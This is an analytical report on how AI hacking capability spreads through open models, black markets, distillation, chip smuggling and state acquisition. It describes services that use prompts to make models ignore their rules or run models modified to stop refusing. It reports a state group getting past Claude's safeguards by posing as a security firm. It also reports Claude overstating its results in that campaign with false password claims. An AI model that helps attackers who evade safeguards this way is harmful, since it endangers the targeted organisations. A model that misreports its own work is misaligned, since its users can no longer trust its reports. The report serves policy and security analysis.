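AISI itself warned against this calculation. In April it had observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it wrote that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would replicate them. Mythos was also far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's hacking index. The forecast is therefore a fair test of whether open developers copy jumps as fast as they copy ordinary progress.

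The result depends on what counts as matching Mythos.

| Standard | Best evidence by November 2026 | Did an open model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network at least once | Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts in July | Yes, slightly early |
| Write working attacks on software flaws about as often | In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14% | Nearly, by September |
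| Equal the April frontier in overall hacking ability | NIST's lag puts GLM-5.3 at about April, Epoch AI's at January or February | Disputed |
| Complete long attacks reliably | GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once | Not shown |

Anthropic's comparison deserves particular attention because the company found GLM-5.3 almost level with Mythos, despite having an interest in showing that Mythos was exceptional. But the comparison measured the success rate for single attacks, which leaves out the long sequences in which the open models do worst.

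Epoch AI's work on the Firefox browser supports the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks, for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Even so, this is a serious ability for a free model to have within five months of a frontier model that its developer thought too dangerous for general release.

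Vals's results are harder to use because nobody has reported how Mythos Preview would do in those two networks. DeepSeek came fairly close to an OpenAI model newer than Mythos Preview, which suggests that DeepSeek might match Mythos Preview there.

The forecast was roughly right about individual skills, but by November nobody had shown that it was right about sustained attacks. It was still useful for planning. A company that assumed in April that criminals would have a free model able to write browser attacks by the end of the summer would have been close. Waiting until open models equaled Mythos on every test would have meant preparing too late.

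### Earlier forecasts

In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), Cottier, You and colleagues found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. They expected the gap to shrink in 2025, largely because Meta planned a much bigger open model, Llama 4. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap had shrunk to an average of three months. But the forecast was wrong about the main cause, because most of the models that narrowed the gap came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers.

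That three-month average would have predicted the next case poorly. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, so at the average lag an open model would have matched it in November. Kimi K2.5 came close with 148.2 in late January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed it with 151.6 in April. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so Kimi K2.5 could count as a match. The lag was five and a half months if it does and eight and a half if it doesn't. An average over many models can also hide slow cases like this one.

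Sacks's estimate of six to nine months fits Epoch AI's lag for GLM-5.3 but is longer than NIST's. Both measurements concern hacking, while Sacks was talking about China's general position, so neither settles whether he was right.

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI judged that the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, because of export controls and China's difficulty in making advanced chips. It quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai, who thought the gap might be widening. The forecast period ends in 2028 at the earliest. So far, Epoch AI's measurements show no clear narrowing. AISI's measurements do, at least in hacking, where its estimate of the gap fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

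### When developers stop publishing

All of these lags depend on somebody choosing to release a strong model. Epoch AI noted in its April essay that companies keep changing their minds about this, and that Meta had moved away from open release and Alibaba seemed to be doing the same. By November, Alibaba had launched the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, China's commerce ministry had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also restrict overseas use of models the ministry considers "world-leading".

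If these policies hold, the lag for hacking could lengthen while the lag for general ability stays at four months. A forecaster would then have to predict separately whether an open developer can match the frontier and whether it will publish the result. The weakened models may also regain their hacking ability. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, calls removing attack material from training a good but imperfect compromise, and OpenAI's experience with biology and gpt-oss gives some reason to doubt that the weakening will last. Capable older models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also remain in circulation.

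One developer is enough to keep the old trend going. Alibaba's caution makes little difference to an attacker if DeepSeek publishes an equally good model the following month.

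## Black markets in AI access, tools and chips

When a developer keeps its weights private or refuses to sell in a country, some people who want its model can't get it legally. Others could get it legally but don't want to give their names, obey the rules or pay the full price. Sellers on criminal forums, messaging apps and grey-market websites serve both groups. They offer chatbots for criminals, access to other people's AI accounts, bulk access for companies that want to distil a rival's model, and smuggled AI chips.

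These markets weaken restrictions most if they supply capability that buyers couldn't otherwise get. If customers mostly want anonymity or a discount, closing a market inconveniences them, but they can still get similar models elsewhere.

### Criminal chatbots

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of AI services sold for crime. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums up to October 2023 and found 25 that advertised a total of 14 such services. They also found 198 free chatbots for the same purposes on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can publish a customised chatbot. Most of the 212 services and chatbots offered to write malicious code, and fewer offered deceptive emails or fake websites.

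The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services on sale, and none of those sellers seems to have trained its own model. Four services ran on OpenAI's models, and two more showed signs of doing so. A seventh appeared to use a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 modified to stop refusing requests. The other two, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were prompts meant to make other developers' models ignore their rules.

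Eight of the 14 services charged monthly fees, from about $65 to $199. BadGPT cost $120 a month and ran on GPT-3.5, which was then free through ChatGPT. Its customers were therefore paying to avoid refusals and to keep their own names off the account. The price was still cheap by underground standards, as a ready-made computer worm called Charybdis cost $399.

WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took the researchers' payments but never sent the promised access, and other buyers complained of similar treatment. WormGPT, the best known of these services, received 84 payments worth $28,325 in about two months of 2023. Lin and colleagues checked that the amounts matched its prices, but some of the buyers may have received nothing. Eighty-four payments is a small number given how much press attention WormGPT attracted. Its seller even blamed the media when he announced its closure.

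The products that did arrive varied in quality. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT were good at writing malicious code that compiled and that common scanners missed, but the services as a group were weak at building fake websites. Code that passes both tests can still fail against a real target. The free chatbots may have reached more people than the paid ones. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots on the same site, though some of the users were probably curious.

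The underground market had "matured" by November 2025, according to the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. Sellers now offered tools that combined several functions, such as writing deceptive emails and researching software flaws, and the group judged that this had made crime easier for people with little skill or money. The tools often still relied on other companies' models. The February 2026 edition reported that Xanthorox, which its sellers presented as an independent model, actually ran on commercial ones.

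A criminal who buys an AI tool still needs the skill to use it. Since January 2026, the security company Sophos has seen more offers on underground forums to hire or partner with specialists who can use AI for others. These advertisements don't prove that anyone took the jobs. The advertisers could probably already get a model, in which case they lacked the skill to use it.

### Stolen and resold accounts

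Access to ordinary commercial models is also sold on black markets. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an investigation for the security company Okta, found sellers charging 70% to 90% less than the standard subscription price. Some had stolen access from paying customers. Others had set up fake accounts to collect the free credit that AI and cloud companies give to new users and start-ups.

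Victims of stolen AI access find out when they receive the bill. In April 2026, a software architect was billed $25,000, and another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. The supply of stolen access is large. One batch of stolen data, which appeared on the messaging app Telegram in August, came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained thousands of login tokens that still worked for major technology and AI providers.

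A reseller called Poison Claude, which offered Anthropic's models, accidentally exposed records showing nearly 900 active users, roughly ten times the number of payments that Lin and colleagues traced to WormGPT. The comparison is loose because the businesses operated three years apart and WormGPT may have taken money in other ways. But it is consistent with a market in which far more people want a cheap frontier model than want a chatbot made for crime.

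Many of these customers may not be criminals in any ordinary sense. Some of the resellers have professional-looking websites, and Kirk thinks some buyers don't realise at first that they are breaking the provider's rules. He also thinks people in China very probably use such services to reach American models they can't buy directly. A programmer in Shanghai who uses a resold account to repair a shop's website gets round a restriction but puts nobody in more danger. The same reseller could also serve an intelligence agency, and the provider would have trouble telling the two customers apart.

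State hackers use this market's methods. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 describes two groups linked to China that had used or tried to use tools for obtaining premium AI accounts in bulk or sharing them. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, however, hackers most often use AI as everyone else does, for research and fixing problems in their code. A model has little reason to refuse such requests, so hackers don't need a special version of it for this work. The market's benefits to them are anonymity and a large usage allowance.

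A stolen account still comes with the provider's safeguards. One hacking group based in China used Google's Gemini several days a week in late 2025, and Google Threat Intelligence Group says Gemini did not comply when the group asked for capabilities that broke the rules. Buyers of resold access therefore have more restricted access than the testers at AISI, who studied the best closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Buyers may also have less privacy than they expect, because everything they type goes through the reseller.

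### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

A company can use the same kind of access to train a competing model. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and it says the developers got around this by using commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

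| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Some of what it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Writing software and using other tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |

Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence from technical records, some of which matched particular employees. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check these records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three had responded publicly to the allegations or to requests for comment.

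Distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic says frontier developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where industry standard practice begins. The fake accounts and the breach of regional restrictions are easier to condemn than the training method. A company that bought the same answers openly might still break Anthropic's terms, but it wouldn't have hidden its identity.

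Anthropic also argues that these developers' rapid progress depends in significant part on what they extracted from American models. This can't be established from the number of exchanges alone. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of them, yet it has produced some of the strongest open-weight models. A few well-chosen answers may help more than millions of routine ones, and DeepSeek may have collected others that Anthropic never noticed. The best test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results, which only the accused companies could do. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the computation a follower needs several-fold. That gives a rough idea of how much distillation might help, but Epoch AI didn't measure these campaigns.

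Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that private companies and researchers around the world, not only in China, had tried to copy Gemini's abilities, in one case with more than 100,000 prompts. By September, Google was describing coordinated campaigns as regular. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some involved more than 100 million prompts. That is about six times the total that Anthropic had attributed to all three Chinese developers, although Google's figure includes images, audio and video as well as text. The US official's accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Fable also concerns this kind of copying.

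Distillation does more lasting damage to a restriction than resale does, because closing a fraudulent account doesn't take back the answers already collected through it. If the company that collected them then publishes its own model's weights, anyone can download some of the restricted model's abilities for free.

### Smuggled chips

American rules restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, which has created a black market in these chips. In 2023, before there was public evidence of large-scale smuggling, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, forecast that smugglers could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried (CNAS 2023). Gregory Allen, a policy researcher, told a US House committee that, according to his industry sources, large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's H100 chip was under way by early 2024. He cited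 journalists at The Information who had interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, eight $100 million deals alone would cover 16,000 chips, which is within the range the think tank had forecast for a whole year. The profits can be very large. In another case, chips originally priced at about $50 million sold for $103 million.

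CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a plausible range of 1% to 40%. The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Those listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers considered this figure unreliable because it rests on sellers' own claims.

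Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) updated these figures.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 forecast | Any one year | None given | Thousands to tens of thousands of chips |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000–440,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000–751,000 |

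Newer chips are more powerful, so Epoch AI also converts the totals into H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one H100. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 of these into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and about as much as Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, so this doesn't mean any one Chinese developer had a cluster on xAI's scale.

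The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators know of $K$ smuggled chips and detect a share $d$ of the trade, the total is

$$T = \frac{K}{d}$$

Suppose 200,000 smuggled chips are known to have reached China. The total would be 250,000 if that is 80% of the trade, or 2 million if it is 10%. Epoch AI allowed for roughly that range of detection rates, with a median of 25%, partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

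To check this estimate, Epoch AI made another from the buyers' side, by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement only modestly supports the estimate, because both calculations use some of the same cases and the method for counting sellers comes largely from CNAS. Averaging the two also makes the final range narrower than either estimate's own range, which is justified only if their errors are fairly independent.

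Smuggled chips add to what Chinese developers can do, but less than the number smuggled suggests. Only two of the 22 notable models that CNAS identified as developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, so foreign hardware clearly mattered. But Chinese companies can often rent similar chips in data centres outside China, which American rules generally permit, according to Epoch AI. Companies that buy smuggled chips own them, so they keep access even if a foreign provider cuts them off or a foreign government changes the rules on renting.

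### Why people pay when good models are free

If buyers of illicit access mainly wanted capability, demand should fall when someone publishes a free model that does the job. Developers have released the open models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 since the start of 2026, but the underground trade in accounts has grown. Mitchell reports that Google found the average price of stolen credentials for AI services more than doubled during the year, and that demand rose sharply for Gemini, Claude and coding assistants. Part of the increase may have other causes. The official price of heavy use has risen, which makes a stolen account more valuable, and providers may have made accounts harder to steal.

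One reason people buy stolen access instead of using an open model is that they don't pay the full cost of running the model. If Kirk's discounts of 70% to 90% applied to GPT-6 Sol in Vals's simulated networks, an attempt would cost about $2 to $14, compared with $2 to $3 for DeepSeek's open model. At the low end of that range, the open model is no longer cheaper. A resold account is also convenient because it works with the software the customer already uses.

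The effect of open models also differs from market to market. They most threaten sellers whose only product is a chatbot that doesn't refuse requests, because people can already download models with the safeguards removed. But these sellers can also repackage the same models for free, as the seller of FreedomGPT apparently did in 2023, and may survive on customers who can't set one up themselves. Resellers of frontier models can still serve people who need sustained work that open models do less well. Good open models help chip smugglers, since someone has to own or rent the hardware to run them.

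Better evidence would come from crimes in which investigators know which model the attacker used, how the attacker got it and whether a lawful substitute would have worked. Few such cases are public. In May 2026, Google's team announced that it had found criminals planning a mass attack with a previously unknown software flaw, and it had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw. The team didn't believe the model was Gemini but named no other, so the case doesn't show whether a black market was involved.

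The evidence so far suggests that these black markets differ in how much they extend capability. Criminal chatbots have mostly been worse or more expensive versions of tools available elsewhere. Resold accounts mostly offer lower prices and anonymity, but they also give access to people in countries where the provider doesn't sell. Bulk distillation and smuggled chips extend capability the most, because they help organisations that already have skilled engineers build or run their own models. If more developers follow Alibaba in withholding weights, the trade in access will matter more, because there will be fewer free substitutes.

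### What enforcement has achieved

Providers fight the account trade mainly by closing accounts, but Anthropic says the reseller networks have no single point of failure because sellers replace each banned account with a new one. Anthropic has responded with better detection, stricter checks on the types of account that fraudsters use most, and changes meant to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model. It also shares technical evidence with other developers and cloud companies. It hasn't published figures showing whether distillation has fallen as a result, and the much larger campaigns that Google described in September suggest that the industry hasn't stopped it.

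Stronger identity checks may work better than bans. In one month of 2026, Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts to create accounts at a single AI video company, from only 251 internet addresses. Kirk says Okta hasn't yet seen a fraudulent sign-up campaign use passkeys, which tie a login to a physical device. Okta sells login security, so it has a reason to emphasise this, and fraudsters may adapt once passkeys are common. Stricter sign-up checks also drive away some honest customers.

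OpenAI's ordinary business decision to retire old models disrupted the early market for criminal chatbots more than any deliberate enforcement that Lin and colleagues recorded. By March 2024, only four of the nine services they had obtained still worked. Two had lost their websites, and three had stopped when OpenAI retired the models they ran on. A seller who relies on an open-weight model doesn't face this risk, because no provider can retire it. After the researchers reported the free chatbots to Poe and FlowGPT, 70% of those on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT remained available.

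Chip smugglers face prison as well as lost business. The US Department of Justice has indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment explicitly places $510 million worth of servers in China. These charges are still allegations. A plea deal in another case, involving the company Hao Global, covered 1,776 chips that investigators believe reached China. Singapore has charged three people with fraud over server sales worth $390 million.

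These cases came after years of weak enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from three reported operations, more than double the US Bureau of Industry and Security's annual budget of $55 million for enforcing export controls. Prosecution also tends to come late. Much of the hardware in the Supermicro case had allegedly reached China before the indictment, and selling restricted chips is legal there. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the break-up of several large operations might reduce smuggling. But the United States had also loosened its export rules on paper by then, which gives buyers less reason to smuggle, so a fall in smuggling wouldn't by itself prove that the prosecutions had worked.

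## How states acquire AI capabilities and pass them on

A government that can't buy AI chips legally can buy them from smugglers, rent computing power abroad, build its own chips and models, download open weights, or steal a model from the company that trained it. Governments with serious ambitions in AI try several of these at once, so blocking one usually delays them less than hoped.

Commey models this with some simple probability. Suppose a state can get an adequate model by several independent routes, and route $j$ succeeds at a rate of $\lambda_j$ per year. The average wait is then

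$$E[T] = \frac{1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If a government could acquire an AI capability by four routes (buying or renting, building, downloading and stealing), and each would take four years on average by itself, then pursuing all four at once would produce the first success in one year on average. Closing one route completely would raise that average to one year and four months. The added delay would probably be shorter than four months in practice, because the government could move money and staff to the remaining routes, which this calculation ignores.

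The routes also overlap. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi built the Falcon models but trained them on an American company's cloud service. Downloading a model is the cheapest route. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to answer questions about military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce them. Within days of the report, Meta announced that US defence agencies could use Llama.

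### American export rules

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Since November 17, 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply such chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to a subsidiary in Malaysia. The same rule applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes.

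The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, with exemptions for certain allies and for small orders such as a university's, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). It also contained the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* (2025). These controls applied to closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and exempted open weights, so a company could have needed a licence to send a model's weights to a foreign data centre but not to publish them.

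The Trump administration abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

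The next major change loosened the controls on China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective January 15, 2026, officials would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of refusing almost all of them. Exporters must certify that the sale won't delay American orders and that shipments to China won't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months in favor of such sales, saying that keeping American chipmakers out of China helped their Chinese competitors.

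China's government had the same competition in mind when it restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use domestic chips. In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters figures in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. It then stopped shipping them a week after Huang left the company and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

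The customer checks also look weak, and a government that can't tell who is buying a chip will have even more trouble finding out who uses it. One approved buyer, New Matrix, was registered at an empty building near Beijing. Its owners had ties to a private equity firm under US restrictions, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front.

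The Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for exports to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, so when officials stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could doubt whether the older requirement still applied. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) relayed a claim that Chinese companies had used this gap to obtain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the requirement was still in force. Data centres that already had such chips could keep using them until further notice.

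### Closing the rental route

Chinese companies could still rent chips that other firms owned. The bureau had advised that its rules didn't cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. On November 16, 2026, it reversed this with a rule on remote access that took effect three days later.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or the other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers access through intermediaries and chips that are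 already installed, if their use changes. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to this list, where certain approved buyers are exempt.

The new limit restricts training much more than use. A company can't train a frontier model on 750 chips, but it can run one. Kimi K3's compressed weights fill 1.4 terabytes, so a copy should fit on two standard servers with eight H200s each. A Chinese agency renting just under the limit could run about 46 copies at once, which is a lot for a hacking unit but very little for a national chatbot.

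The rule may also face a legal challenge. The bureau had supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. The bureau's announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as evidence of a split within the government.

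The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which was the only US export control written specifically for finished models. However, the United States now controls the hardware more tightly than before.

### Rival offers to the rest of the world

On the day it released the remote-access rule, the Commerce Department also chose 33 groups of companies to sell American AI abroad. The programme uses the administration's name for AI, "Super Intelligence", but the packages contain existing chips, data tools, models, security and applications. Selected groups get help with marketing and financing, and priority when they apply for export licences. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* notes that selection doesn't come with an export contract. From November 30, companies could also form groups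 for particular deals without offering a complete package.

The AI Exports Program aims to persuade foreign governments to buy American systems before they buy Chinese ones. Huawei has been expanding in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. For example, if Microsoft would have built a data centre without help, the programme achieves nothing by supporting it.

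China can offer hardware too, but its most attractive products are its free, open-source AI models. In July 2025, its government published an action plan for global AI governance that promoted open-source AI and assistance to developing countries, and its premier proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. Some governments have already adopted Chinese models. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, had built earlier versions of its Southeast Asian language model on models from Meta and Google, but in November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen.

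Recipients may get the models before they can supervise them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Chinese-backed World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for overseeing data, supply chains and open-source AI. The report calls for coordinated oversight of open models and more help for countries that lack evaluation tools, which fits Beijing's diplomacy. But China has also drafted a ban on exporting models that can attack critical infrastructure. Beijing seems to want the influence that open models bring without giving away their most dangerous abilities.

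Each of these policies slows one route and tends to speed up another.

| Policy | What it slows | What it may speed up |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on chip sales to China | Buying | Chinese chipmaking, renting abroad, smuggling, distillation |
| Licences for the H200 | Chinese chipmaking, if companies buy American instead | Buying |
| US remote-access rule | Renting at large scale | Building data centres in China, renting below the limit |
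| US full-stack exports | Partners' purchases from Huawei | Partners' access to American chips, and chances to divert them |
| Chinese open-weight releases | Partners' dependence on American models | Downloading by everyone, including China's rivals |

The last column is inferred from incentives, and nobody has measured most of it. For example, China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so American controls can't have caused all of its progress. But China's limits on H200 imports are good evidence that a state will give up some capability now to protect its ability to build later.

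### Access and power

Two governments can have the same model and get very different results from it. Michael Horowitz explains why in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory holds that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its cost and on how much an armed force has to change to use it. Rich states have an advantage when an innovation is expensive, particularly if the technology has no commercial version to share the expense. Armed forces adapt more easily when they are willing to experiment and have less invested in their old ways of fighting. Aircraft carriers required both a lot of money and new ways of operating, so very few navies mastered them. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required less reorganisation.

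The theory predicts that some uses of AI will spread faster than others. In 2018, Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine, which has many uses, and argued that commercially available AI would spread quickly and give whoever had it first only a short lead. The use of AI in espionage should spread early, because a hacking unit can add a model to work it already does. Using AI to speed up a whole chain of command should take much longer, because a general staff has to change who makes decisions. This should favour militaries that are flexible over those that are merely rich.

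In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely across its economy, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. He disputes the common view that a country rises by dominating the most important new industry. Germany led the United States in much of the science behind the industries of the late nineteenth century, especially chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained more mechanical engineers and used machine tools across many more industries.

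Ding's theory predicts that the country with the best model in 2026 won't necessarily gain the most from AI. A six-month lead over a rival matters little if factories and hospitals take twenty years to use either country's models well. Training technicians and setting common standards should matter more than reaching each new capability first. The theory also suggests that China's open models are more important at home than abroad, since a cheap model that any provincial company can adapt helps the technology spread.

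The theories fit together fairly well, but both assume that people and organisations limit how fast a technology can be used. That assumption is weaker for AI, because an AI agent can do some of the work of the skilled staff that a weak organisation lacks, so AI might lower the barrier to its own adoption. Ding's argument is also about national productivity, so it applies less to stealing another state's secrets, which doesn't require a productive economy.

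### Espionage

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign that AI had largely carried out. The company detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. They got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a legitimate security company.

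Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

Security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic had published almost no technical evidence that others could use to check it or look for the same intruders, and some researchers couldn't see why hackers would get so much more out of Claude than honest security testers did. The hackers relied mostly on ordinary, widely available tools. China denied involvement. The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret because it measures the share of tasks Claude did, not how difficult they were. If people chose the targets and approved each major step, their 10–20% of the tasks may have required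 most of the judgement.

Even on a sceptical reading, the campaign supports Horowitz's prediction that espionage would be an early use of AI. A state group was able to use a model from a company that refuses to sell to China, without having to build its own or reorganise itself.

Most of the cases that became public in 2026 were less dramatic. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that North Korean hackers had used Gemini to profile valuable targets, and that an Iranian group had used it to research people it planned to approach. Junior analysts do this sort of work. Using AI for it saves a spy agency time without changing what the agency can do, although the time saved may matter more to a small agency than to a large one.

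These cases are a biased sample because they come from companies that can monitor their own customers. A spy agency that runs GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 on its own servers leaves these companies no record of its use. As open models improve, the public will learn less about state use from company reports.

### Surveillance and its export

The best evidence on AI and surveillance comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Andrew Kao combined records of nearly three million Chinese government contracts with data on local protests. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. Protests are more common in good weather, so the economists used weather to test whether the technology reduced them. Good weather led to fewer protests where police had bought more of the technology than it did elsewhere. Companies that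 won these contracts also later developed more software, for private customers as well as the state.

So autocratic government and AI development helped each other, at least in this industry. The weather comparison is useful because the weather doesn't depend on how worried local officials are. It is less useful for separating the effect of the cameras from that of any extra police officials may have hired at the same time.

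In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found 201 international deals involving facial recognition by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The economists found no such pattern in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

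These purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but the cameras may not have caused it. A government that has decided to suppress protests might buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year. The study gives much stronger evidence about who buys the technology than about how it affects their institutions. The deals also predate current language models, which could make surveillance cheaper by reading messages and reports as well as recognising faces.

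### Military use

The US Army's experience with the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps soldiers find targets, supports Horowitz's point about organisation. The researcher Emelia Probasco reported in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps had used the system to match the output of the most efficient US targeting cell of the Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps had been running regular exercises since 2020 to reach this level, with software engineers working alongside the soldiers. A military that bought the same software without running similar exercises would probably get much less from it.

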